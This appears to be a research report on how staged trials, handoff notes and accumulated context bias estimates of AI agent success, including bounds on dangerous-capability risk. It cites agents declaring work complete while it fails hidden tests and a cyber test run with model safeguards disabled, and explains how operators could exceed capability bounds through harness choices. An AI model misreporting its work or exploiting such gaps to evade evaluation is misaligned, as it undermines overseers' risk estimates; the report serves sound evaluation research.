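| A prose summary | 42.8% |
| A structured note | 52.1% |
| The full history | 57.9% |
| The correct state of the task | 85.3% |

GPT-4.1 wrote the summaries and notes from the history, without access to the answers. With the full history, GPT-5.4 still had to work out which facts were current and which actions were complete. In the last row, it did not have to do this, and its success rate was 1.47 times as high. An evaluator who describes the state perfectly could get an overestimate in the same way.

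Most stage descriptions would produce a smaller difference than the correct state did in HSC-Bench. That state contained many of the values the agent had to report, so it came close to supplying the answer. Li and colleagues also selected tasks on which GPT-5.4 did well with the correct state and less well with only recent text, which makes the differences look larger.

Changing the model seems to have mattered less than changing the text it received. GPT-5 passed 53.0% of the tasks when it continued from its own full history, close to GPT-5.4's 57.9%. Six models that took over from GPT-5 passed between 42% and 58% with the full history. All six scored 7 to 12 percentage points higher with the structured note than with the latest part of the transcript.

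A new session can repeat a completed step even when the handoff note correctly records it as done. In 19 of the tasks, both the structured note and the recent transcript explicitly recorded that the address change was complete. Across the six models, 2 of the 114 sessions with the structured note changed the address again, both on the same task. None of the sessions with the recent transcript did.

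### Notes about something the agent is still working out

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) compared an agent's own notes with a correct description in 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one game, the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how the dials must be set, but the agent has to discover this by trying different settings.

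An agent played each game eight times and earned between 0 and 5 marks on each attempt, or life. The layout changed between lives but the rules didn't, so a record of successful moves helped only if the agent understood the rule behind them. Liu compared an agent that kept its whole history with a chain of new sessions, each given only a note of up to 300 characters from the previous session. Other sessions received either nothing or a note of the same length in which the game's designer explained the rules.

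| What the agent received | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.41 |
| A note from the previous session | 4.12 | 3.77 | 2.40 |
| Its own full history | 4.57 | 4.41 | 3.07 |
| The designer's note | 4.99 | 4.96 | 4.68 |

The second and third rows are average marks for the last four lives, when the agents had had time to learn. In those lives, Sol reached the final goal 57% of the time with notes and 74% of the time with its full history. If we treat the full-history agent as the full run, using the agent's own notes underestimates performance and using the designer's note overestimates it.

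The designer's note also hid most of the difference between the models. Sol earned 1.34 more marks than Terra when they had their own histories, but only 0.28 more when they had the designer's note. Terra could follow the rules almost as well as Sol but was much worse at discovering them. An evaluator who gave both models the rules would therefore overestimate Terra more than Sol.

Liu designed the games so that this kind of knowledge would matter, and kept only those that a reference model usually won with the designer's note and usually lost without it. The difference would be smaller in a task that the agent could complete from its files.

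Writing a good note was also difficult. Several of the designer's notes contained every rule but didn't help the reference model enough until Liu reworded them. An evaluator who tests only one wording might mistake an unclear note for a limit of the agent.

### Why information drops out of the notes

Starting a new session from a handoff note differs from continuing with the full history in three ways: the session is new, the text is much shorter, and the agent that wrote the latest note may have seen only the previous note and its own part of the work. Liu separated these differences on the ten games where Sol had lost the most from using notes.

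| What each new life received | Average marks |
|---|---|
| A 300-character note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note based on the full record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| The full record, in a new session | 4.29 |
| The full history, in the same session | 4.24 |

Starting a new session made no measurable difference when the agent had the full record. Compressing that record once lowered the score by 0.82 marks, and writing each note from the previous one lowered it by another 1.82. These are the ten worst games, so the total loss is larger than usual. Across all 56 games, letting the writer of each note read the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks Sol had lost.

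According to Liu, this happens because notes contain conclusions. If an agent has to see several lives before it can work out a rule, the early observations don't yet mean anything to it, so it leaves them out of the note. The next session then can't combine them with its own observations. The drop in the June readings is missing from the air-pollution note for the same reason.

The losses fit this explanation. In games that Sol won within two lives when it kept its history, using notes instead lowered its score by only 0.03 marks. The drop was 0.62 marks in games that took it three or four lives, and 1.01 marks in games that took longer or that it never won.

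Longer notes helped, probably because they had room for observations as well as conclusions. On the ten worst games, raising the limit from 300 to 1,500 characters increased Sol's average from 1.65 to 3.83. Asking the agent to revise the previous note, or to list what it had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference. The agent can't follow an instruction to include the important facts if it doesn't know which ones they are.

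### How losses add up over several handoffs

Across the 56 games, 89% of the facts that were correct in one of Sol's notes were also correct in the next, and 14% of the missing facts appeared in the next note. If x is the share of facts that a note contains, and we ignore the few false ones, the next note should contain about

0.89x + 0.14(1 − x)

Starting from the 30% Liu measured after the first life, this gives 48% after the fifth and eventually levels off at 56%. The actual share reached 50% by the fifth life and stayed there. Sol kept learning new facts but also kept losing old ones, so the notes never became complete.

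An agent that plays the same game again has repeated chances to rediscover a fact, but in a task with different stages it may have only one chance to find it. If only stage 1 involves the publisher's page, a warning in the first handoff note has to be kept through three more rewrites to reach stage 5. If each rewrite has an 89% chance of keeping the warning, the chance that it reaches stage 5 is 70%.

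A note can also keep a fact but weaken the requirement attached to it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested requirements that should have stopped an agent from acting, such as the need for an approval it didn't have. Handoffs that passed the requirements on directly weakened none of them. A single rewrite weakened or removed 34% to 77%, depending on the kind of rewrite, and compression over several simulated steps affected 97%. The office tasks were artificial, so the rates may differ in real work.

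How these losses affect a chained estimate depends on whether the full run also passes notes between sessions. If it does, the losses are part of its true success rate, and starting trials from an accurate description leaves them out of the estimate, as it does errors in summaries. If the full run keeps its whole history, the losses occur only in trials that use notes, and the estimate is too low.

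In the June example, the rate was 1.33 times the true rate with the correct explanation and half the true rate without it. If the same ratios held at all four later stages, the chained estimate would be about 3.2 times too high with correct explanations and 16 times too low without them. Real descriptions will probably explain some things and omit others, so the errors may partly cancel.

### Which text comes closest to a full run

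If the harness normally starts a new session after each stage, the trial closest to a real run starts from the agent's own files and the note it wrote about them. The files and the note should come from the same run, because a note describes a particular set of files.

When the harness keeps the full history, a handoff note brings the trial's success rate closer to the full run's if the fresh context was lowering it through missing information. But if the old text is mainly a distraction, a good note can move the trial further from the full run. Suppose an agent passes stage 3 in 50% of attempts with its history and 60% with only the files. A note that raises the 60% to 65% helps the agent but increases the error in the estimate from 10 percentage points to 15.

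An evaluator's description is most likely to hide a failure when the agent wrongly believes its earlier work is finished. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 198 cases in which an agent had declared a task complete but its work failed hidden tests. It gave new sessions the original request and the faulty work, without a note or warning. On coding tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, the success rates of five recent models were 21 to 54 percentage points lower than when they started from the original code. In 59% to 88% of the failed attempts, exactly the same tests were still failing at the end.

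Much of this work was nearly correct. The median DeepSWE case passed 98.4% of the hidden tests, so it could have passed a less thorough milestone check and moved on to the next stage. If a description listed the remaining faults, the new session would not have to discover that anything was wrong, and a prepared state would remove the faults. The agent's own note would probably describe the work as complete, so a trial that used it would preserve both the faults and the mistaken belief that there were none.

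## How can the effect of accumulated context be measured?

An evaluator can measure the effect of accumulated context by starting the same stage many times from the same files, with and without the history. Three other starting conditions show how much the agent's own files matter, whether a handoff note can replace the history, and how much harm comes from context length alone.

### An experiment with five groups

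In stage 3 of the air-pollution task, for example, the agent fits a model. The evaluator runs the whole task many times, and whenever a run passes stage 2, the harness saves a snapshot of the environment, the context and the remaining budget. New attempts at stage 3 then start in five ways. The success rates below are invented, and the first three are the same as in the earlier example.

| Group | Files at the start | What the model receives besides the instructions | Success rate |
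|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared | The evaluator's table | Nothing | 60% |
| Reached | The agent's own files | Nothing | 40% |
| History | The agent's own files | The full history of stages 1 and 2 | 50% |
| Note | The agent's own files | A handoff note the agent wrote after stage 2 | 46% |
| Filler | The agent's own files | Neutral text as long as the history | 36% |

Each effect is the ratio of two rates.

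| Effect | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start-state effect | Reached ÷ prepared | 0.67 |
| Context effect | History ÷ reached | 1.25 |
| Effect of the note | Note ÷ reached | 1.15 |
| Effect of length alone | Filler ÷ reached | 0.90 |
| Effect of the history's content | History ÷ filler | 1.39 |

The context effect is the product of the last two rows (0.90 × 1.39). In this example, the content of the history helps a lot and its length does some harm. Comparing only the history and reached groups would not separate these two effects.

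Du and colleagues found that essays and blank spaces, used as filler, lower accuracy by different amounts. Length therefore has no single effect, so an evaluator should try two kinds of filler if possible.

None of the studies described so far includes all five groups. A smaller version can measure the context effect by adding only one fresh-context attempt from each snapshot. The full runs already supply the history group because they continue into stage 3.

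### Keeping everything else the same

The five groups need the same model, tools, instructions, final check and remaining budget. For example, if a run reaches stage 3 with 40 of its 100 turns left, every attempt from that snapshot gets 40 turns. The prepared group has no snapshots, so the evaluator can give each of its attempts the remaining budget of a randomly chosen snapshot.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a shrinking step budget can look like harm from something else. The researchers restarted coding agents from many points in failed runs to find where the chance of success fell most. For ten of the runs, they repeated the test with the full 100 steps at every point. The largest fall stayed within three steps of its original place in only six of the ten, and any shift was to a later step.

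The instructions for stage 3 cause a smaller problem, because in a full run nobody sends the agent a new message when it passes stage 2. The evaluator can check whether the message matters by continuing some snapshots with nothing added, as Shen and colleagues did, and comparing the results with the original full runs. They also restarted five tasks from the beginning and found success rates consistent with those of the original runs. If a check like this fails, something about the restart has changed the agent's chances of success.

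The snapshots should come from every run that passed stage 2, whether or not it later succeeded. Shen and colleagues used only failed runs, which suited their purpose but would make a stage look harder than it is. The checkpoints in *When to Forget* all came from runs that later succeeded, so they had the opposite bias.

### What a snapshot has to contain

A snapshot should include everything listed earlier as part of an agent's state. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent-training system that copies a whole workspace while it is in use. The system briefly freezes the workspace and records the running programs, their memory, the files and the connections between programs.

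The system closes connections to outside services and lets each copy open its own, but it can't undo changes outside the workspace. *Planarian* (2026) describes snapshots that also cover the remote services an agent has changed, even if a service has no function for saving its state. Without such snapshots, the evaluator needs simulated services.

The snapshot must also include the exact text the model would have received next. If the harness has already compacted the history, that text is the summary and the latest turns.

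Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *When Should an Agent Refresh?*, set out a protocol that an evaluator could adapt. They were testing ways to reduce the computation that a model needs to read a long context, and wanted to compare them on real agent histories:

1. An agent works on each task until its context fills a chosen share of the available space, such as 60%, 75% or 90%.
2. The harness saves the transcript, the files and programs, the remaining tool calls and tokens, and the state of any random-number generators.
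3. Every method under comparison continues from the same snapshots.

Wang and colleagues selected snapshots only by length and by whether the run was still going, so later success couldn't influence the choice. They also counted the runs that produced no snapshot. To measure the context effect at stage 3, an evaluator would save a snapshot when the run passes stage 2 instead of at a certain length, and vary the text rather than the method of reading it.

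The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes checkpoints that are already tied to milestones. NorthCUA is a family of models that operate computers through the screen. To collect training examples on hard tasks, its developers let an agent attempt one milestone at a time. When an attempt passes, they save the workspace and the full record of actions so far, along with a context that covers completed work, useful findings and remaining goals. In one task, an agent built a greenhouse café in a 3D modeling program. From a checkpoint with the frame and furniture finished, one continuation left the glass opaque and failed, while two others passed.

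Each of these checkpoints contains the material for three of the five groups. The workspace alone provides the reached group, the workspace with the saved context approximates the note group, and the full record provides the history group. The developers wanted successful examples, so they didn't compare these groups.

### Rebuilding a state by replay

If nobody saved a snapshot, the evaluator may be able to rebuild the state by rerunning the recorded tool calls in a new environment. The evaluator should also reuse the model's recorded replies, because a hosted model's output can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness (*Causal Agent Replay*, 2026).

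After each replayed command, Shen and colleagues compared the output and the changed files with the original record, ignoring harmless differences such as times and temporary file names. They rebuilt 70 of 94 runs this way and dropped the rest. Dropping them avoids starting points that don't match the original runs, but it also excludes tasks whose tools give unpredictable output, where the context effect could be different.

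An imperfect replay can be hard to notice. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs of an old agent in AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps. With the original settings, 42 replays reproduced the same outputs, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised the number to 68.

Most of the mismatches were harmless. In 25 of the 29 rejected runs, the text about an expiring login token differed, and at least 24 of those 25 still ended with the same database and test result. In the other four, the databases held different data even though all the printed output matched.

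In another case, two rebuilt copies passed all the checks but still behaved differently. The first had used a single login token throughout, while the second had used 20. When Liu and Lu logged out the current token, the token printed at the start stopped working in the first copy but could still be used to create a playlist in the second. An agent that found the old token in its history would succeed or fail depending on how the evaluator had rebuilt the state.

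Replay can also call live systems by accident. *NovaFabric* (2026) reports a test in which the system reused the model's stored replies but sent the tool calls to live systems. Only two of ten workloads finished within five minutes, because the others were waiting for real network connections. Using stored tool results avoids this up to the point where the stage starts. After that, the agent may make calls that aren't in the record, and the environment has to respond to them.

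Random events in the environment need separate treatment. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random. Its snapshots didn't record how far the random-number generator had advanced, so apparently identical copies could have different tool failures. A good solution is to choose ten random seeds per snapshot and use the same ten in every group. This gives the groups the same starting random conditions while still letting the ten attempts within each group vary.

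Repeating an attempt that crashed for technical reasons is reasonable if the harness was at fault, but not always if the agent caused the crash. Shen and colleagues excluded and repeated 178 continuations that the system had stopped, mostly on one task where the obvious wrong fix creates an endless loop. They note that doing so can only raise the measured success rate.

### How many attempts are needed?

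Suppose the true success rates in two groups are a and b. At a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

independent attempts.

| Success rates | Attempts per group |
|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | about 390 |
| 60% and 55% | about 1,530 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |

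The last row is the most troublesome for safety tests. The success rate doubles, but both rates are so low that successes are scarce.

These figures assume independent attempts, and attempts from the same snapshot are not independent. If the agent's table is badly flawed, all ten attempts that start from it are likely to fail. With m attempts per snapshot and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the success rate is larger by a factor of

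1 + (m − 1)ρ

For ten attempts and a correlation of 0.2, this is 2.8. The 390 attempts then become about 1,090, from 109 snapshots.

Using the same snapshots in both groups can recover much of this loss, because a flawed table lowers both rates. Let r be the correlation, across snapshots, between the agent's chances in the two groups. If the two rates are similar, the factor for the difference between them is

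(1 − ρ) + mρ(1 − r)

With the same ten attempts and ρ = 0.2, the factor falls to 0.8 if the history has the same effect at every snapshot (r = 1), so about 310 attempts per group are enough. If r is 0.5, the factor is 1.8 and each group needs about 700. This reduction doesn't apply to the start-state effect, because the prepared group doesn't use the snapshots.

Spreading a fixed number of attempts over more snapshots gives a more precise result, but snapshots can be expensive because an evaluator might need dozens of runs to get one that passes stage 2. If a snapshot costs 25 times as much as an attempt from it, and the outcomes of attempts from the same snapshot have a correlation of 0.2, ten attempts per snapshot give the most precise success rate for a given budget (√(25 × 0.8 / 0.2) = 10).

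The evaluator can calculate a confidence interval by resampling snapshots, keeping all the attempts from each one together. If the snapshots come from several tasks, the evaluator should resample tasks instead. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, did this 2,000 times.

Identifying which individual histories hurt performance takes many attempts from each snapshot. When Shen and colleagues ran two sets of eight continuations from the same point, the success rates usually agreed but could differ by as much as 38 percentage points. Testing several effects also increases the chance of a false positive, so the evaluator should choose the main comparison in advance.

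### When no run reaches the stage

The experiment needs runs that pass the earlier stages, and on a dangerous task there may be none. If 1% of runs reach stage 3, the evaluator needs about 2,000 runs to get 20 snapshots. If none do, the evaluator has to get the history from another source.

| Substitute for the missing history | How it differs from a real one | Likely error in the measured success rate |
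|---|---|---|
| The agent's transcript from a run with help | It contains hints, and the files are better than the agent's own | Too high |
| Another model's transcript | It contains that model's findings, habits and mistakes | Usually too high if the model is stronger |
| A transcript that the evaluator writes | It is shorter and tidier, or doesn't quite fit the files | Too high if it gives away conclusions, too low if it confuses the agent |

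Evaluators should give an agent as little help as possible. Dokme and colleagues gave agents four levels of help after an error: none, a notice that something was wrong, the location of the error, and a plan for repairing it. Across 12 models, agents corrected 2% of errors at each of the first three levels and 11% with a plan. An evaluator can start with a notice and give a plan only if the agent still can't pass the stage. NorthCUA's developers keep any guidance they supplied in the saved transcript, so the agent's later actions still make sense.

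The evaluator could also correct the files without telling the agent, but then the agent's history would no longer match the files. In a separate test by Dokme and colleagues, the harness corrected the error, and agents undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

Another model's transcript is often the easiest to get. *SecondChance* started most of its continuations from a different model's history, so it could compare all 12 models on the same errors. Using another model's history can't show how each model would cope with its own. Usually only a stronger model will have reached the late stage, and the experiments on switching models found that a stronger model's history tends to help a weaker one.

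A constructed transcript gives the evaluator the most control over length and content. However, someone who knows the answer is unlikely to write 100,000 tokens of plausible dead ends. Joining transcripts from separate stage trials adds realistic mistakes, but the stage 1 and stage 2 transcripts describe different raw files.

Often only one stage blocks the agent. Suppose it never passes stage 2 but sometimes passes stages 3 and 4 from prepared states. The evaluator can start it at a prepared stage 3 and let it continue into stage 4 without clearing the context. The agent then enters stage 4 with the context and files from its own work on stage 3. That context doesn't include stages 1 and 2, so the trial could miss the harm from a very long context or the benefit of something the agent would have learned earlier.

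The evaluator can test any substitute at an earlier stage that the agent does reach. If the success rate at stage 2 is 50% with real histories and 60% with another model's, the substitute probably inflates the success rate at stage 3 as well, though the size of the error may differ.

### Reporting an estimate with a range

An evaluator will rarely measure the effects at every stage, but the report can still include them as a range. Suppose the agent passes each of the five stage trials 60% of the time, giving a chained estimate of 7.8%. At stage 3, the measured success rate is 50% with carried context from reached states, so the two effects together multiply that stage's success rate by 0.83 (50/60).

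If each rate came from 390 attempts, with ten per snapshot and a correlation of 0.2 in the history group, the 95% confidence interval for this ratio is 0.69 to 1.00. For the three unmeasured stages, the evaluator assumes a combined effect between 0.7 and 1.3.

| Stage | Basis for the combined effect | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same start as a full run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 4 and 5 | Assumed for each | 0.7 | 1 | 1.3 |
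| 3 | Measured | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Estimate for the whole task | | 1.8% | 6.5% | 17% |

The evaluator could report 6.5%, with a range of 1.8% to 17%. The limits depend on assumptions and are reached only if every effect is at its extreme in the same direction, so the range is not a confidence interval. The range also leaves out sampling error in the stage-trial rates and any successful runs that bypass the milestones.

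The assumed limits need to be justified. A range of 0.7 to 1.3 might be plausible for coding, where most progress is saved in the files, but it would be much too narrow for search tasks like those in *CompAct-Bench*, where the context effect was about 2 or more.

It also helps to report how large the effects would have to be to change a decision. If the decision depends on whether success exceeds 10%, a combined effect of about 1.065 at each of the four later stages would raise 7.8% above that threshold. Detecting an effect that small at a single stage would take about 2,400 independent attempts per group, so the evaluator would have to treat the question as open.

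When every fresh-context trial of a stage fails, multiplying the observed success rate by an assumed effect of context always gives zero. The evaluator should instead use an upper limit for the rate, which is about 3% after 100 failures at 95% confidence. If the agent succeeds with its accumulated context, the evaluator should report the two rates separately because their ratio isn't meaningful.

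The average context effect is enough to correct the estimate for one full run, but not to support the risk bound by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, which requires its limit to hold after every history. Even if the average effect is 1, some histories could double the agent's chances while others greatly reduce them.

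## What does the gap mean for a claim that a model cannot do a task?

When an agent fails every stage trial, a developer can calculate an upper limit on its chance of completing the whole task. The limit holds only if nothing during a run makes a later stage easier than it was in the trials. If accumulated context only lowers success, the limit is too high, which is the safer error. But a developer shouldn't rely on this drop in success as a safeguard, because whoever runs the agent may be able to avoid it by clearing the context.

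### How failed trials limit the risk

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a record with no successes a clean sheet. They analyze one from Phuong and colleagues' tests for dangerous capabilities, in which two early Gemini models attempted a task with four milestones. Each model failed all ten unguided trials at every milestone.

Ten failures don't prove that the success rate is zero. An agent that passes a stage 31% of the time still has a 1-in-40 chance of failing ten trials in a row, so at 97.5% confidence, ten failures at one stage rule out only rates above 31%. The four rates can't plausibly all be that high, because the agent would then have had to be unlucky 40 times. If they are equal, 40 failures have at least a 1-in-40 chance when

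(1 − p)⁴⁰ ≥ 1/40

which means that p is at most 0.088. Unequal rates that fit the record equally well have a smaller product, so the chance of passing all four stages in a row is at most 0.088⁴, or about 6 in 100,000.

An operator (the person or organization that runs the agent) could let it try many times. How quickly the risk grows then depends on what the agent loses when it fails. In the following table, an attempt is one try at one milestone.

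| After a failed attempt | Attempts that keep the risk below 1% |
|---|---|
| The agent loses all its progress | 185 |
| The agent keeps every milestone it has passed | 10 |

In the first case, the agent needs four successes in a row. Such a run can end at B − 3 places in a series of B attempts, so the risk is at most (B − 3) × 0.088⁴. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a more exact calculation by computer raises that limit to 185. In the second case, any four successes are enough.

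If the operator makes 40 attempts, as many as the evaluator did, the evaluator's record of no successes limits the risk to about 0.2% when every failure erases all progress, but only to 47% when progress is kept. More testing also helps much less when progress is kept. Doubling the failures per milestone from ten to 20 raises the number of attempts the simpler calculation allows from 169 to 2,427 when progress is lost, but only from 10 to 19 when it is kept.

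Operators can usually keep progress by saving a copy of the environment after each milestone. A developer who assumes that failure erases all progress therefore needs a reason, for example that one failed attempt would alert a defender, who would then shut the agent out.

### The assumption that stage trials don't test

All these limits depend on the assumption that, after every possible history, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than in the stage trials. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, because it lets results from prepared states apply to real runs. Running more of the same trials measures the stage rates more precisely but doesn't test the assumption.

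Suppose each stage rate is 0.088, but the accumulated history doubles it at the three later stages. The chance of completing the task in one uninterrupted run is then eight times as high, or about 1 in 2,100. If the agent always restarts from the beginning after a failure, the risk that it completes the task at least once in 166 tries is 7.7% instead of 1%. If it keeps its progress, the risk from ten stage attempts rises from 0.8% to 4.7%.

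A developer who can justify a maximum context effect can include it in the calculation. If the history at most doubles the success rate at each later stage, 18 failures per stage support the same limit for a single run as ten did when the effect was ignored. Justifying the maximum takes much more work than running the extra trials. In the search tasks described earlier, giving the agent a summary of its history more than quadrupled its success after the latest cut.

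An average effect of 1 doesn't guarantee that the product of the stage rates matches the full-run success rate. Suppose half of all runs make an early discovery that doubles their success rate at every later stage, while the other half make a mistake that reduces it to zero. The average rate at stage 2 is still 0.088, but only runs with the discovery reach stage 3, so the full-run success rate is four times the product of the stage rates (½ × 2 × 2 × 2).

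### The case for and against fresh trials as a cautious test

If accumulated context can only distract or mislead the agent, a fresh context gives it the best possible start. An evaluator can further reduce the risk of underestimating the agent by preparing good files and describing them accurately. That help would make the results a poor forecast of useful work, but it makes failure stronger evidence that the agent can't do the task. The argument is strongest for tasks such as fixing software, where the files contain most of the progress.

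The claim is weaker when success depends on a discovery that the evaluator doesn't know about and so can't put in the stage description. The agent could then pass the stage in a full run but fail every fresh-context trial.

The limit can also fail because the agent learns from earlier attempts at the same stage. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit answers to the same problem repeatedly within a run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, resubmitting raised success by 25 percentage points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they didn't. Some of the gain came from having more guesses, and on three of the other four tests, the feedback made no significant difference. But on some tasks, an agent that learns it has failed can use its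 next attempt better, and a calculation that gives every attempt the same chance of success doesn't account for this.

### The operator chooses the harness

So far, this report has used "true success rate" to mean the rate with the same harness as in the evaluation. That is the right comparison for a company predicting how its own agent will perform, but a safety claim may have to cover other harnesses. If a developer releases a model's weights or sells access to it, outsiders can decide when to clear the context, what to put in a note and how often to retry.

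Suppose an agent has the following success rates at the last three stages of a dangerous task.

| Stage | Fresh context | Full history | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| All three | 3.2% | 1.6% | 6.4% |

An operator could exceed the fresh-context estimate of 3.2%, even though it is twice the success rate of ordinary full runs. They could clear the context before stage 2, restore the saved history for stage 3 and clear it again before stage 4. If these choices didn't affect the other stages, the agent would succeed 6.4% of the time, twice the estimate. The operator wouldn't have to know in advance which context was better, because with a saved copy of the environment they could try both. An evaluator who compared the estimate only with ordinary full runs might therefore wrongly conclude that it was cautious.

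The agent's poor performance with a long context is therefore not a reason for the developer to lower the estimate to 1.6%. That figure applies only to operators who leave the history in place.

The harness can make a large difference even for a very capable model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on games whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep. Its best score was 99.9%, at a lower cost, with a harness that preserved its reasoning between turns and compacted long conversations. At the low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The operator would gain here by keeping more of the history. A test that used only notes would have missed most of what the model could do at the low setting.

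### A million steps without a long context

MAKER, the Towers of Hanoi system described earlier, is an extreme example of avoiding a long context. It solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. When earlier researchers had models write out the whole solution in one response, success fell to zero beyond five or six disks.

MAKER makes a new call to the model for every move:

1. The harness gives the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
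2. The model returns the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The harness discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, since these are more likely to be wrong.
4. It collects further answers until one has three more votes than any other, then passes the resulting position to the next call.

The voting matters as much as the short contexts. If the model made one error in 1,000 moves, its chance of making a million correct moves in a row would be practically zero. When the right answer competes with a single wrong one, and the model gives the right one with probability p, a lead of k votes selects it with probability

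1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If errors are independent, then with p = 0.999 and k = 3 the chance of error is about one in a billion per move, and the whole solution succeeds 99.9% of the time. Some moves were harder than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting, but *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports that the system made every move correctly. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that answers without reasoning first.

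An evaluator who multiplied the success rates of single answers would have concluded that the task was impossible. The rates would have been accurate, but the calculation would have left out the ability of the operator's harness to correct errors between steps. Multiplying single-attempt success rates therefore doesn't give an upper limit on what an operator can achieve, even when every stage starts with a fresh context.

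Voting wouldn't help much at the low success rates in the clean-sheet example. If an agent passes a stage 8.8% of the time, its most common result may well be wrong. The operator would need a way to recognize a success, such as checking whether a server responds. With that check and ten tries, the agent would pass the stage 60% of the time.

### Where splitting the task doesn't work

The Towers of Hanoi is unusually easy to split into small steps because the researchers supplied the strategy, a short list describes the whole state, and every step has the same form. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* distinguishes carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and its main experiment tests only execution. The paper does not establish which important problems can't be split this way. *InfiAgent* (2026), which describes another system for long tasks, says MAKER's approach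 has limited use in open-ended research.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that dividing work among agents can help or hurt a great deal. The study compared a single agent with teams of agents that had the same tools and total computation. On financial analysis, which separates easily into parts, the best kind of team scored 81% higher than the single agent. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower.

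Kim and colleagues attribute the losses partly to lost context. A single agent can see its whole history, while a team has to compress what it knows into messages, much as a new session depends on a handoff note. The teams also had to use part of a fixed budget on coordination. One agent that restarts at each milestone has less to coordinate, and a determined operator could pay for more computation, so these figures probably overstate how much performance is lost by restarting.

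For tasks like the planning game, the harm from a long context may be hard to avoid, because clearing the context would also remove information the agent needs. A developer could then reasonably argue that the harm is a real obstacle. But the developer would need to show that the agent also fails with good notes, with compaction and with restarts at different points, because a low success rate in one simple harness isn't enough evidence.

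### Larger budgets can reveal more ability

Operators also choose how long the agent may work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested recent models on cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times the typical size. In AISI's tests, which used compaction, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, which would deter few operators.

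AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If this happened at each of four stages, the product of the four success rates would rise from about 0.0006% to 0.8%, a factor of about 1,300. Ten failures with the smaller budget therefore can't support a claim about what the model cannot do for operators who use the larger one.

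A small token budget understates a model's ability most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cybersecurity task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens. If success is still rising when a test ends, AISI treats the score as a lower bound on the model's ability, but a claim that a model cannot do a task needs an upper bound.

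Runs of this length go far beyond one context window, so a long history doesn't prevent these agents from succeeding, though it may still slow them down. AISI's success curves can't fall as the budget grows, because a run that succeeds at 5 million tokens also counts as a success at 50 million.

McFadyen and colleagues compared long runs with restarts by using the same total number of tokens for either one long run or ten shorter runs, each started from the beginning. The ten runs counted as a success if any of them succeeded. The results are averages across six models.

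| Test | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics with code) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Restarting helped much less on the last three tests, where starting over erases the work the agent has built up in its environment. Newer models also tended to gain less from restarts, and three of them did better on FrontierMath with one long run, although that test had only 12 problems. Because these restarts erased the agent's progress, the results don't show how well it would do if the operator restarted it from a saved milestone.

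More computation doesn't always help. McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain on HealthBench from extending a single run beyond the usual budget. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that ten leading models stopped improving as their runs got longer and had trouble picking the correct result from several attempts. A developer can use a plateau like this as evidence that a larger budget wouldn't change the answer, at least in the harnesses tested.

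A claim that a model cannot do a task needs new evidence for each new model. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest simulated network attack in all 12 runs in December 2026. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network had no deliberately planted route for an attacker, and that the testers had disabled the model's cyber safeguards. The full runs show that the model can do the task with those safeguards off, whatever a chained estimate might have predicted.
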